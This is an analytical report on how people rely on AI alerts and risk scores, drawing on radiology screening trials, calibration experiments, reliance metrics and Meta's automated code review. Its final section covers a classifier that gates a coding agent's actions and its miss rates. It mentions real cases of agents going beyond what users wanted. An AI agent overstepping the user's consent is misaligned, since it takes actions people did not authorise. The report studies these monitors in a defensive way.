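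Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the advice agreed with it less often than those who saw it from the start, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first may therefore prevent some errors of commission but also lead operators to reject some good advice. It also requires the operator to examine every case, which is impractical when a nurse relies on the alerts to decide which patients to examine.

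### Accountability

Holding people accountable for their decisions can help, depending on what they are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, told participants in a simulated flight task that they would have to justify some aspect of their performance. Those accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission. In an earlier simulator study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, accountability imposed by the researchers made no clear difference, but pilots who felt personally responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

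Fear of blame can also increase over-reliance. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even when they doubted it. A hospital that reviews only the alerts its staff override creates similar pressure, because staff don't risk criticism by following a wrong alert. Reviewing a sample of accepted alerts and of cases without an alert would make staff answerable for following wrong alerts and for missing problems that raised no alert.

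## Whether showing the score helps the operator

An on-off alarm shows that the score has crossed the threshold, but not by how much. One proposal is to replace it with an alert that shows the score, or a few levels of it, so that the operator can match the response to the probability of a hazard.

Suppose 80 of a ward's next 100 alerts each have a 10% chance of being real, and the other 20 each have an 80% chance. About 24 of the 100 will be real, so an on-off alarm has a PPV of 24%. Nurses who have time to check only 20 alerts will find about five real ones if they cannot tell the alerts apart, and about 16 if they can see the probabilities and choose the 20 most likely to be real.

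The probability also determines how much further evidence the nurse should want. For simplicity, suppose a needless response is as bad as a miss. At 80%, the odds of a hazard are 4 to 1, so the nurse should respond unless the patient's signs are at least four times as typical of a harmless case as of a real one. At 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, so the nurse should respond only if the signs are at least nine times as typical of a real case. With an on-off alarm, the odds are about 1 to 3 for every alert, so the nurse would always look for signs about three times as typical of a real case. A nurse who does this will respond too readily to unlikely alerts and too reluctantly to likely ones.

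### Likelihood alarms

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz introduced this kind of alert in 1988 as the "likelihood alarm display". Their participants did a tracking task while deciding whether a set of four numbers came from a signal or from noise. The alarm had four levels, from silence to urgent, to show how likely a signal was. Participants could use this extra information in their decisions and divide their attention better between the two tasks. The added levels did not necessarily make the work more demanding.

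Most later comparisons also favour graded alerts. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) lists six studies in which people did better with graded alerts than with on-off alerts, and two that found no such benefit. One of the six, *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014), tested graded alerts called likelihood alarms on people with several tasks, including when they could check the raw data. These alarms are meant to help operators choose which alerts to check, so that they neither ignore them all nor check every one.

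The two negative results Bartlett and McCarley cite come from Wickens and Colcombe's study of a three-level cockpit alert and a 2014 study by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk. But *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by the same team as the 2014 study, reported fewer wrong decisions with a three-level alarm than with an on-off one, and fewer still with four levels. Bartlett and McCarley may have meant a different experiment by that team.

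Operators who can see which alerts are unlikely may answer fewer alerts in total but reach more real hazards. Nurses who answer 50 of the 100 on-off alerts at random reach 12 real hazards. If they can see the probabilities and answer 19 of the 20 likely alerts and 16 of the 80 unlikely ones, they reach about 17 hazards with 35 responses. But they miss about six of the eight hazards among the unlikely alerts, instead of four, so a hospital would still need some way of catching those.

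### How far people fall short of the ideal

Bartlett and McCarley measured how well people combine an aid's graded judgement with their own. In three experiments with about 36 participants each, people decided whether an image of orange and blue dots was mostly orange or blue. The colours were split 52% to 48%, so the task was hard. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer before each image appeared. In two of the experiments, it also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14".

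That number was very informative. Given how the experimenters generated it, a strength of 2.14 meant the odds were more than 600 to 1 that the aid was right, while 0.2 meant they were less than 2 to 1. People working alone were right about 84% of the time, odds of about 5 to 1, so they should have followed the aid when the number was high and relied mostly on their own judgment when it was close to zero.

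Signal detection theory predicts how well an ideal user would do. If the person and the aid make independent errors, their combined ability to separate the two kinds of image is

d′ of the team = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²)

The aid had a d′ of 3 and the participants had about 2. Combining the two optimally would give a d′ of about 3.6, or about 96% correct. Participants with the aid were right about 90% of the time, which was better than they had done alone but worse than if they had copied the aid's answer every time.

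The table compares their pooled results with seven strategies. A positive number means that the strategy would have done better than the participants did.

| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Weight each side's evidence by its quality | 1.00 |
| Give both sides' evidence equal weight | 0.92 |
| Use only the aid's answer, with the best cutoff after each | 0.69 |
| Say "orange" if either the person or the aid does | 0.46 |
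| Follow whichever of the two is better | 0.29 |
| Defer to the aid 93% of the time, at random | 0.11 |
| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

Showing the strength as a number made no detectable difference. The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments that showed the number, and by 0.55 in the experiment that didn't. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people ignored the number to save effort. Their best explanation for the rest of the shortfall is that people shifted their cutoff in the right direction after the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have.

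A score of "2.14" may mean little to someone who knows only that higher is better, so Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, ran three more experiments in which the aid gave its judgement as a raw signal level, a confidence rating, a likelihood ratio, words, or words combined with a position on the screen. People used the aid very inefficiently in every format. When Bartlett varied the aid's accuracy between 60% and 96%, people came closer to ideal use with the worse aids, but only because the ideal response to a nearly useless aid is to ignore it.

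*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found that pairs of people combined their judgements substantially more efficiently than a person working with an aid did.

These results do not rule out the benefit that Sorkin and colleagues reported. The participants judging dots had no second task and looked at every image, so the number could help them only by improving their judgement of each image. Operators with a second task can also use a likelihood alarm to decide what to look at, and they can do this without any mental averaging. For example, a nurse who has 100 alerts and time to check 20 only has to start with the highest scores.

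### Scores that overstate or understate the risk

A displayed probability can also mislead. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with photographs from New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants said which city each photograph came from, saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and could then change their own answer. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. Participants saw one of three versions of the AI, all right 70% of the time, which differed only in their average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%. In one experiment, 126 people practised on ten photographs without feedback. In another, a different 126 people first read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and saw the right answer after each practice photograph. Everyone then judged 30 photographs without feedback.

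| Average confidence shown | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation or feedback** | | | |
| Rate of adopting the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Participants who recognised the bias | 29% | – | 26% |
| **Explanation and practice feedback** | | | |
| Rate of adopting the AI's advice | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI (points) | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
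| Participants who recognised the bias | 76% | – | 74% |

When the displayed confidence was off by ten points, people lost about 40% of the benefit of the advice. Without an explanation, they accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one. Few noticed the bias, which is unsurprising, since even someone who knew all the answers could hardly tell 70% accuracy from 80% in ten photographs.

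The explanation helped people recognise the bias, mostly because it had told them the answer, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. People with the overconfident AI accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice, and they came to think the AI was less accurate, although its accuracy had not changed. The wording may have contributed, because the explanation illustrated overconfidence with an AI that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Telling people to subtract ten points from the displayed confidence would have been more useful, and recalibrating the display would have made the subtraction unnecessary.

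People can learn the correction themselves if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people an AI's confidence and asked them to judge whether the AI was right. The participants had no other useful evidence and saw the answer right after each of 50 trials. The table shows how often they judged correctly.

| AI's confidence | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
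| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers modelled how people learned to interpret the AI's confidence with the equation used for logistic scaling, in which perceived log-odds equal *a* + *b* × displayed log-odds. At the start, people treated a displayed confidence of 50% as a chance of about 65%. They then lowered *a* if the AI was overconfident and raised it if the AI was underconfident. Both groups increased *b* as they learned how informative the confidence was. With the reversed scale, people needed a negative *b* to interpret the confidence correctly, and 44% of them never got much better than chance.

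The conditions were unusually favourable. People saw the AI make about 25 errors in 50 trials, and someone who used the confidence score perfectly could have judged 97% of trials correctly. Nurses usually get far less feedback. The distortion also stayed the same, whereas a hospital's score can drift.

### Whether calibration is enough

People may also respond too weakly to a calibrated score. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed 150 people a forecast of rain and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people saw the chance that a borrower would repay a loan and said how likely they were to approve it. Isotonic regression reduced the expected calibration error of the rain forecasts from 0.089 to 0.008, but changed neither people's stated trust nor how closely their decisions followed the forecasts. The result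 was the same for loans.

Decisions did follow the scores more closely when Nizri and colleagues also corrected for how people perceive probabilities. In prospect theory, a model of choice under risk from behavioural economics, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The correction compensates by moving the displayed figure closer to 0% or 100%, so a true risk of 80% appears as about 90% and one of 10% as about 5%. Following a score more closely doesn't necessarily mean deciding better. The correction also misleads anyone who takes the display literally. For example, a nurse who examines every patient with a risk of 10% or more would pass over a patient whose true risk of 10% appeared as 5%.

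Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately overstated the confidence of the advice they showed people. They first recorded how people responded to advice that was right about 80% of the time, on tasks such as dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. People were right 64% to 73% of the time before seeing the advice and 74% to 77% after, so they would have done better to copy it. The researchers then used a model of how people responded to choose how much to exaggerate the confidence, and people who saw the exaggerated version gave more accurate final answers.

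This seems to contradict the experiment with city photographs, where overconfidence reduced accuracy. One difference is that the advice there was only about five points more accurate than people working alone, compared with roughly 7 to 16 points in Vodrahalli and colleagues' tasks. Exaggerating an adviser's confidence can correct under-reliance when the adviser is much better than the person, but when it is only slightly better, people give up many correct answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues say the method can mislead users and is unsuitable for practical use. In an alerting system, it would also hide the doubtful cases, which are the ones an operator most needs to check.

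Even an honestly reported score can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw the AI's confidence relied on the AI less both when it was wrong and when it was right. People may also pay more attention to reasons than to a number. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people played a question-answering game with AI partners. Confidence did not strongly predict whether they changed their answers, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes by 12%.

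### Tying the display to the cost of errors

An operator can't decide what to do from a calibrated probability alone. A security analyst who sees "15% likely to be an attack" may close the alert because 15% sounds low, even if a missed attack would be harmful enough to justify investigating. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes showing the analyst a calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation that accounts for the harm from each kind of error. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for investigating is 1 / (1 + 10), or 9.1%.

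The study tested the idea by simulation on a public set of network records, using two detection models. Simulated analysts in the baseline condition investigated everything with a raw score of at least 50%. Those in the misaligned condition required 70%, and those in the aligned condition investigated everything with a calibrated probability of at least 9.1%. The study counted each missed attack as equal to ten false alarms.

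| | Baseline | Misaligned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | | | |
| Missed attacks | 23,693 | 32,490 | 2,286 |
| False alarms | 12,959 | 9,285 | 20,396 |
| Cost | 249,889 | 334,185 | 43,256 |
| **Random forest** | | | |
| Missed attacks | 27,400 | 27,509 | 77 |
| False alarms | 12,034 | 7,681 | 18,007 |
| Cost | 286,034 | 282,771 | 18,777 |

The test had no human participants. The 70% rule is an assumption about how analysts read raw confidence, and the aligned condition assumes that they always follow the recommendation. The table therefore shows how much a lower threshold would save at these costs, but not whether a new display would get analysts to use it. The simulation also changes the threshold and the calibration together, so isolating the effect of calibration would require a condition that applies the 9.1% threshold to raw scores.

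The uncertainty label has no effect in the simulation. Under the proposed safety rule, analysts also investigate alerts below the 9.1% threshold if their uncertainty is high, but "high" means a probability between 45% and 55%, so every such alert is already far above the threshold.

Chowdhury and Tanvir plan a study with 40 people, 25 from a university and 15 from industry, who would sort the same alerts using each of the three displays. The study would measure missed attacks, false alarms and decision time. Because the aligned display combines a calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation, even a clear improvement wouldn't show which had helped.

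### Measuring appropriate reliance

To test whether a display improves reliance, many researchers measure the share of cases in which people's final decisions agree with the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, calls this the agreement fraction. This measure can't distinguish a nurse who examined the patient and independently reached the same conclusion as the alert from one who obeyed the alert without checking.

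To measure reliance, researchers often record a person's decision before and after they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that only cases where the first decision and the advice differ are informative. Suppose two nurses each judge 100 patients and disagree with the system about 20 of them. For each nurse, the system is right about 12 of the 20 and the nurse is right about the other eight.

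| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the system is right | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Switches when the system is wrong | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Final agreement with the system | 93 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Disagreements decided correctly | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Both nurses have the same agreement fraction, and both switch 13 times, but nurse A makes better decisions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two measures that distinguish them. Relative AI reliance is how often a person corrects a wrong first decision when the advice is correct. It is 75% for nurse A and 58% for nurse B. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps a correct first decision when the advice is wrong. It is 50% for nurse A and 25% for nurse B.

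Researchers can measure how much a person relies on a displayed probability with the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves from their first estimate towards the system's figure, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A nurse who first estimates a risk of 20%, sees 60% and settles on 30% has moved a quarter of the way, a weight of 0.25. Whether that is too little depends on how good the nurse's first estimate was.

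All of these measures require a first decision, and asking people for one can change what they do afterwards, as it did for the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study.

Relative reliance is also based on how each decision turned out. If an alert has a 10% chance of being real and a check costs more than it would save on average, ignoring the alert is the right decision, but it will count as under-reliance one time in ten, when the alert is real. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information but doesn't know the outcome.

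Suppose that, given the score and the nurse's own evidence, the system has a 90% chance of being right in ten of the 20 disagreements and a 30% chance in the other ten. The ideal decision-maker follows the system only in the 90% group and gets 16 right on average (9 + 7). Always following the system would get 12 right. Both nurses follow it 13 times, three more times than the ideal decision-maker. Someone who also followed it 13 times, but chose the cases in which the system was most likely to be right, would get 14.8 right.

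Guo and colleagues use these figures to split the loss into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the system too often or too seldom, and is 16 − 14.8 = 1.2 decisions for each nurse. *Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases, and is 1.8 decisions for nurse A and 5.8 for nurse B. To compare experiments on one scale, they divide both losses by 4, which is the difference between the ideal result (16) and the better result of always following the system or always ignoring it (12).

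The split matters for deciding what to fix. Telling nurse B to trust the system less could recover at most 1.2 decisions, while helping nurse B tell the 90% cases from the 30% cases could recover 5.8. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. People did follow it too often, but this reduced their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions did.

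In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding their judgement to the AI's. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether people and an AI can do better together than either can alone, whatever the AI displayed.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that such measures, including Guo and colleagues' framework, suit only well-defined problems, where the goals, the options and the value of each outcome are already settled. They imagine a hiker whose navigation aid correctly identifies the shorter of two paths. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter from a storm, slips and is hurt. The advice was correct about distance, but the hiker needed a path with shelter.

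This objection applies to some alerts more than others. For a smoke alarm, people largely agree on what counts as a fire and how bad it is to miss one. For a sepsis alert, experts disagree about which patients have sepsis, and the nurse can do more than accept or reject the alert. A nurse who orders a blood test and returns in an hour may have made the best decision available, but a study that records only "followed" or "ignored" cannot represent that choice. Researchers can add such options to the decision-theoretic calculation if they can say how much an hour's delay harms a patient who turns out to have sepsis.

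## Using the score to decide how much human review a case gets

An organisation can also use a score to decide how much human review each case gets. It can set two thresholds, giving little or no review to cases below the lower one, extra review to cases above the upper one, and ordinary review to the rest. For example, a breast-screening service could let software clear the mammograms with the lowest scores, have one radiologist read those in the middle, and have two read those with the highest scores.

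### Where to put the two thresholds

A review is worth doing if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let *R* be the cost of one review, *H* the harm avoided by finding a hazard and *p* the probability that the case is a hazard. Let *s* be the share of hazards that this review finds and that nobody would find without it. The review is worthwhile when

*p* ≥ *R* / (*s* × *H*)

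This formula balances misses against review time instead of false alarms, which the formula for a single alert threshold used. It gives two different thresholds because a second reviewer mostly finds hazards the first has already found.

Suppose a screening service considers finding one cancer worth 1,000 mammogram readings. The first reader finds 80% of cancers, so a first reading is worthwhile if the risk of cancer is at least 1 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 0.125%. A second reader finds another 10%, so a second reading is worthwhile if the risk is at least 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. Mammograms with a risk below 0.125% then need no reader, those between 0.125% and 1% need one, and those above 1% need two.

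Reviews can also do harm by raising false alarms. If a reading leads to needless further tests for 2% of healthy women, and the service counts each such case as equivalent to 50 readings, then the total burden of a reading doubles (1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2), and so do both thresholds.

These thresholds only work if the score is accurate at very low risks. The difference between 0.1% and 0.3% would be almost invisible on a reliability diagram, but it determines whether anyone reads the mammogram. Checking such small risks takes a lot of data. If a service looks back at 1,000 mammograms with a score of 0.1% and finds no cancers, the true risk could be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the risk is below 0.125% would take about 2,400 mammograms with no cancers. Estimates at the top of the scale can also be unreliable, because few cases score that high.

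### Choosing a threshold from past mammograms

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) examines the lower threshold, the score below which no radiologist would read the mammogram. It uses 114,229 screening mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco, 864 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. Radiologists had read every mammogram, so the researchers knew which cancers the radiologists had found and could simulate clearing the mammograms that Mirai, an open-source risk model, scored low.

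| Clear all scores up to | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms cleared | 11,287 (10%) | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 3 | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers radiologists had found | 2 | 30 | 141 |
| Needless recalls avoided | 593 | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Cancers radiologists had missed among the rest | 147 | 129 | 66 |

The threshold of 0.20 comes from Youden's J, a common rule that picks the point where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. The rule does not account for how bad a missed cancer is. Because there were 131 mammograms without cancer for each one with it, the rule in effect gives one missed cancer the same weight as 131 needless readings.

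A service willing to do 1,000 readings to find one cancer would choose a much lower threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.03 to 0.04 clears 9,520 more mammograms but misses seven cancers that radiologists had found, saving 1,360 readings per cancer missed. Raising it again to 0.05 saves only 630 readings per cancer missed, so the service would stop at about 0.04 and clear 29% of its mammograms. Even with 114,229 mammograms, this choice depends on seven cancers in one step and twelve in the next, so the threshold could easily have been different by chance. There are even fewer cancers at the bottom of the scale, where three in 11,287 mammograms are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 18,000 to one in 1,300.

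Mirai's scores were not calibrated probabilities for these patients. Only 2.2% of the mammograms with scores above 0.20 came from women with cancer. Another hospital would therefore have to choose its threshold from its own counts.

Clearing some mammograms might also help radiologists with the rest, because they would have fewer to read and a larger share of those would have cancers. With a threshold of 0.05, radiologists would still read 129 mammograms with cancers they had originally missed. If they now found 30% of these cancers, they would find 39 more, which exceeds the 30 lost through clearing. They would break even at 23%. With a threshold of 0.20, they would read only 66 mammograms with originally missed cancers, so even finding all of them would not make up for the 141 lost. Bernstein and colleagues chose the 30% as an illustration, and the true figure is unknown.

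### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a more cautious design, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they read the mammogram without the marks before turning them on. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest scores, they were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

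*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the trial's first report, shows how unevenly the cancers were distributed. It covers the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The last column assumes a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, the rate the report uses.

| Score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer | Reading time per cancer |
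|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (one reader) | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 | 102 hours |
| 8–9 (one reader) | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | 4 hours |
| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | 33 minutes |

A service willing to do at most 1,000 readings to find one cancer would have no one read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. The trial's more cautious design also avoided the legal uncertainty of letting software read mammograms alone.

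The case for a second reader is strong when a mammogram has a score of 10. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for every 2,270 second readings. If those cancers had the same spread of scores as the cancers found in the trial, a second reader would find one for about every 190 mammograms with a score of 10, and one for about every 14,000 with lower scores. The difference is probably smaller, because cancers that readers miss tend to have lower scores. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of cancers found at screening had a score of 10, compared with 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening.

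*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of readings and cancers found for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds results after two years of follow-up. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

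| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings. Its rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial narrowly met its goal. The trial is good evidence that the AI-supported method did not make screening much worse, but it does not establish that the method reduces interval cancers.

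The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because most of it comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening in the AI group. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If radiologists in the AI group had found only 262 cancers, as in the standard group, sensitivity would have been 76.2% instead of 80.5%. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused illness, or might have been equally treatable at the next screening. However, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and each group had three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type least likely to cause harm.

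The trial cannot show which part of the method produced these results, because radiologists in the AI group saw both scores and marks on suspicious areas, and fewer of their cases had a second reading. Taking away a second reader is unlikely to reveal more cancers, so the marks or the scores probably account for the increase. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, includes some separate evidence for the marks from a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram. Radiologists in that study found 13.8% more cancers with the software's support than without it.

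The researchers showed radiologists the scores because they expected that knowing cancer was rare among low scores would lead to fewer false alarms there, and that knowing it was common among high scores would lead to fewer missed cancers. The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women whose scores were in the top 1%, so they did not simply follow the software. Isolating each effect would require more groups, such as one with the marks and two readers for every woman, and one that assigned readers using a score they could not see.

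A service elsewhere might save more or less reading time. The manufacturer set the scale so that about 10% of mammograms would have a score of 10, but only 7.2% did in the Swedish trial. In a population where 15% had that score, the same rule would require about twice as many second readings.

### PRAIM and labels for confident cases only

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a German study, PRAIM, in which software labelled only the cases at the two ends of its scale. It tagged 57% of mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing at first, but if the radiologist judged the mammogram normal, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The other 42% or so had no label. Two radiologists still read every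 mammogram.

The study covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. It was not randomized. The 119 radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, and some used it for mammograms tagged as normal but switched to other software for the rest, so the AI group contained more easy cases. After statistical adjustment for the radiologists and the tags, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Without adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so much of the estimated benefit depends on the adjustment being right.

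The safety net appeared 2,233 times in the AI group. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer, about one for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but some would probably have been found anyway, because another radiologist independently read the same mammograms.

The normal tag saved time but may have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with the tag and 30 seconds on those without a label. In the AI group, they found one cancer for every 7,700 mammograms that the software classified as normal. In the control group, where radiologists used ordinary software without the tags, they found one for every 4,300. These rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and the groups differed in other ways, so the gap could be due to chance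 or to those differences. But radiologists trusting the tag too much could also explain it.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, and the recall rate 15% lower. This calculation subtracts only the cancers that radiologists found among the tagged mammograms. Any they missed would appear later as interval cancers, which the study had not yet counted.

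### Learning to defer

PRAIM's software leaves the cases it is least sure about to the radiologists' unaided judgement. This makes sense if radiologists do better than the software on those cases, but some cases are hard for both. *Learning to defer* trains a system to hand over the cases on which the person is more likely than the system to be right. In this invented example, the person has time for only 200 of 1,000 scans.

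| Scans | Number | System right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 98% | 96% |
| Blurred | 200 | 70% | 65% |
| Showing an implant | 200 | 80% | 95% |

The system alone gets 888 scans right. If it hands the person the blurred scans, where it is least accurate, the total falls to 878 because the person is even worse at reading them. If it hands over the scans with implants instead, the total rises to 918.

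To train such a system, developers need the correct answer and a person's answer for each training case. For each case, the system either answers or hands the case to the person. It incurs a penalty if the resulting answer is wrong, whether the system or the person gave it. It also incurs a smaller penalty for every case it hands over, to represent the person's time. Training adjusts the system to reduce the total penalty. With ideal training, the system hands over a case when the person is enough more likely to be right to outweigh the penalty for their time. If some errors are worse than others, the developers can give those errors larger penalties.

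The result depends on whose answers the developers used. A system trained on a specialist's answers may hand over cases that a trainee gets wrong. People can also perform differently once the system chooses their cases. Someone who used to read a mixture of scans may tire when every scan is difficult. If the system hands over very few real hazards, the person may start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one, as people did in the experiments on rare targets. The developers would then need to collect new answers under the new conditions and retrain the system.

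### Changes to software

Software companies face a similar shortage of reviewers. At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share that people reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company responded by using a model to rank changes by how likely they are to cause a serious problem, such as an outage.

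By default, a change written by a person can go live before human review only if it is among the 5% with the lowest risk. A colleague must review it afterwards unless it also passes stricter checks. Changes from automated tools with good safety records can skip human review if they are in the half with the lowest risk. A language model also checks most of these changes for signs of risk. Changes that fail any of the checks go to a human reviewer.

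The system has approved and released more than 331,000 changes. Engineers had to undo these changes a third as often as other changes, and serious incidents were 50 times rarer. But the system selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so they should do better than the rest even if the automated review adds nothing. A fairer test would randomly send some of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

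The evidence on where to put the threshold is weaker. Meta relaxed it from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer, but their safety figures cover the whole rollout and do not compare the periods before and after the threshold changed. A threshold based on rank also sets no limit on risk. If all code became twice as risky and the company updated the ranking, the safer half would still qualify.

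### AI agents that ask for permission

AI coding agents run commands and edit files on a developer's computer. Many ask for permission before each action that could do damage, which can mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

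A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the actions are harmless. Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. In each tester's coding session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would never actually run. The testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working on a practice project, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own work.

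Anthropic's alternative lets a classifier, a separate AI model, decide which actions go ahead. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six of the commands it allowed, so combining their refusals with the classifier's would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. Anthropic makes money from the product and so has an interest in the result, but the gap between the classifier and the testers is too large for modest flaws in the test to explain.

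The classifier sorts actions by how much checking they need. Reading files and editing those in the user's project need no check. Other actions go through a fast filter that tends to block uncertain cases. Whatever it flags then goes through a slower check. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

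| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

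Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions reaching this classifier are dangerous. It will block about eight of them and 40 harmless ones, so its PPV is about 17%. The false alarms do little harm, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task. The user is asked to step in only if the agent can't make progress, for example after three blocks in a row. The two dangerous actions that get through matter more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

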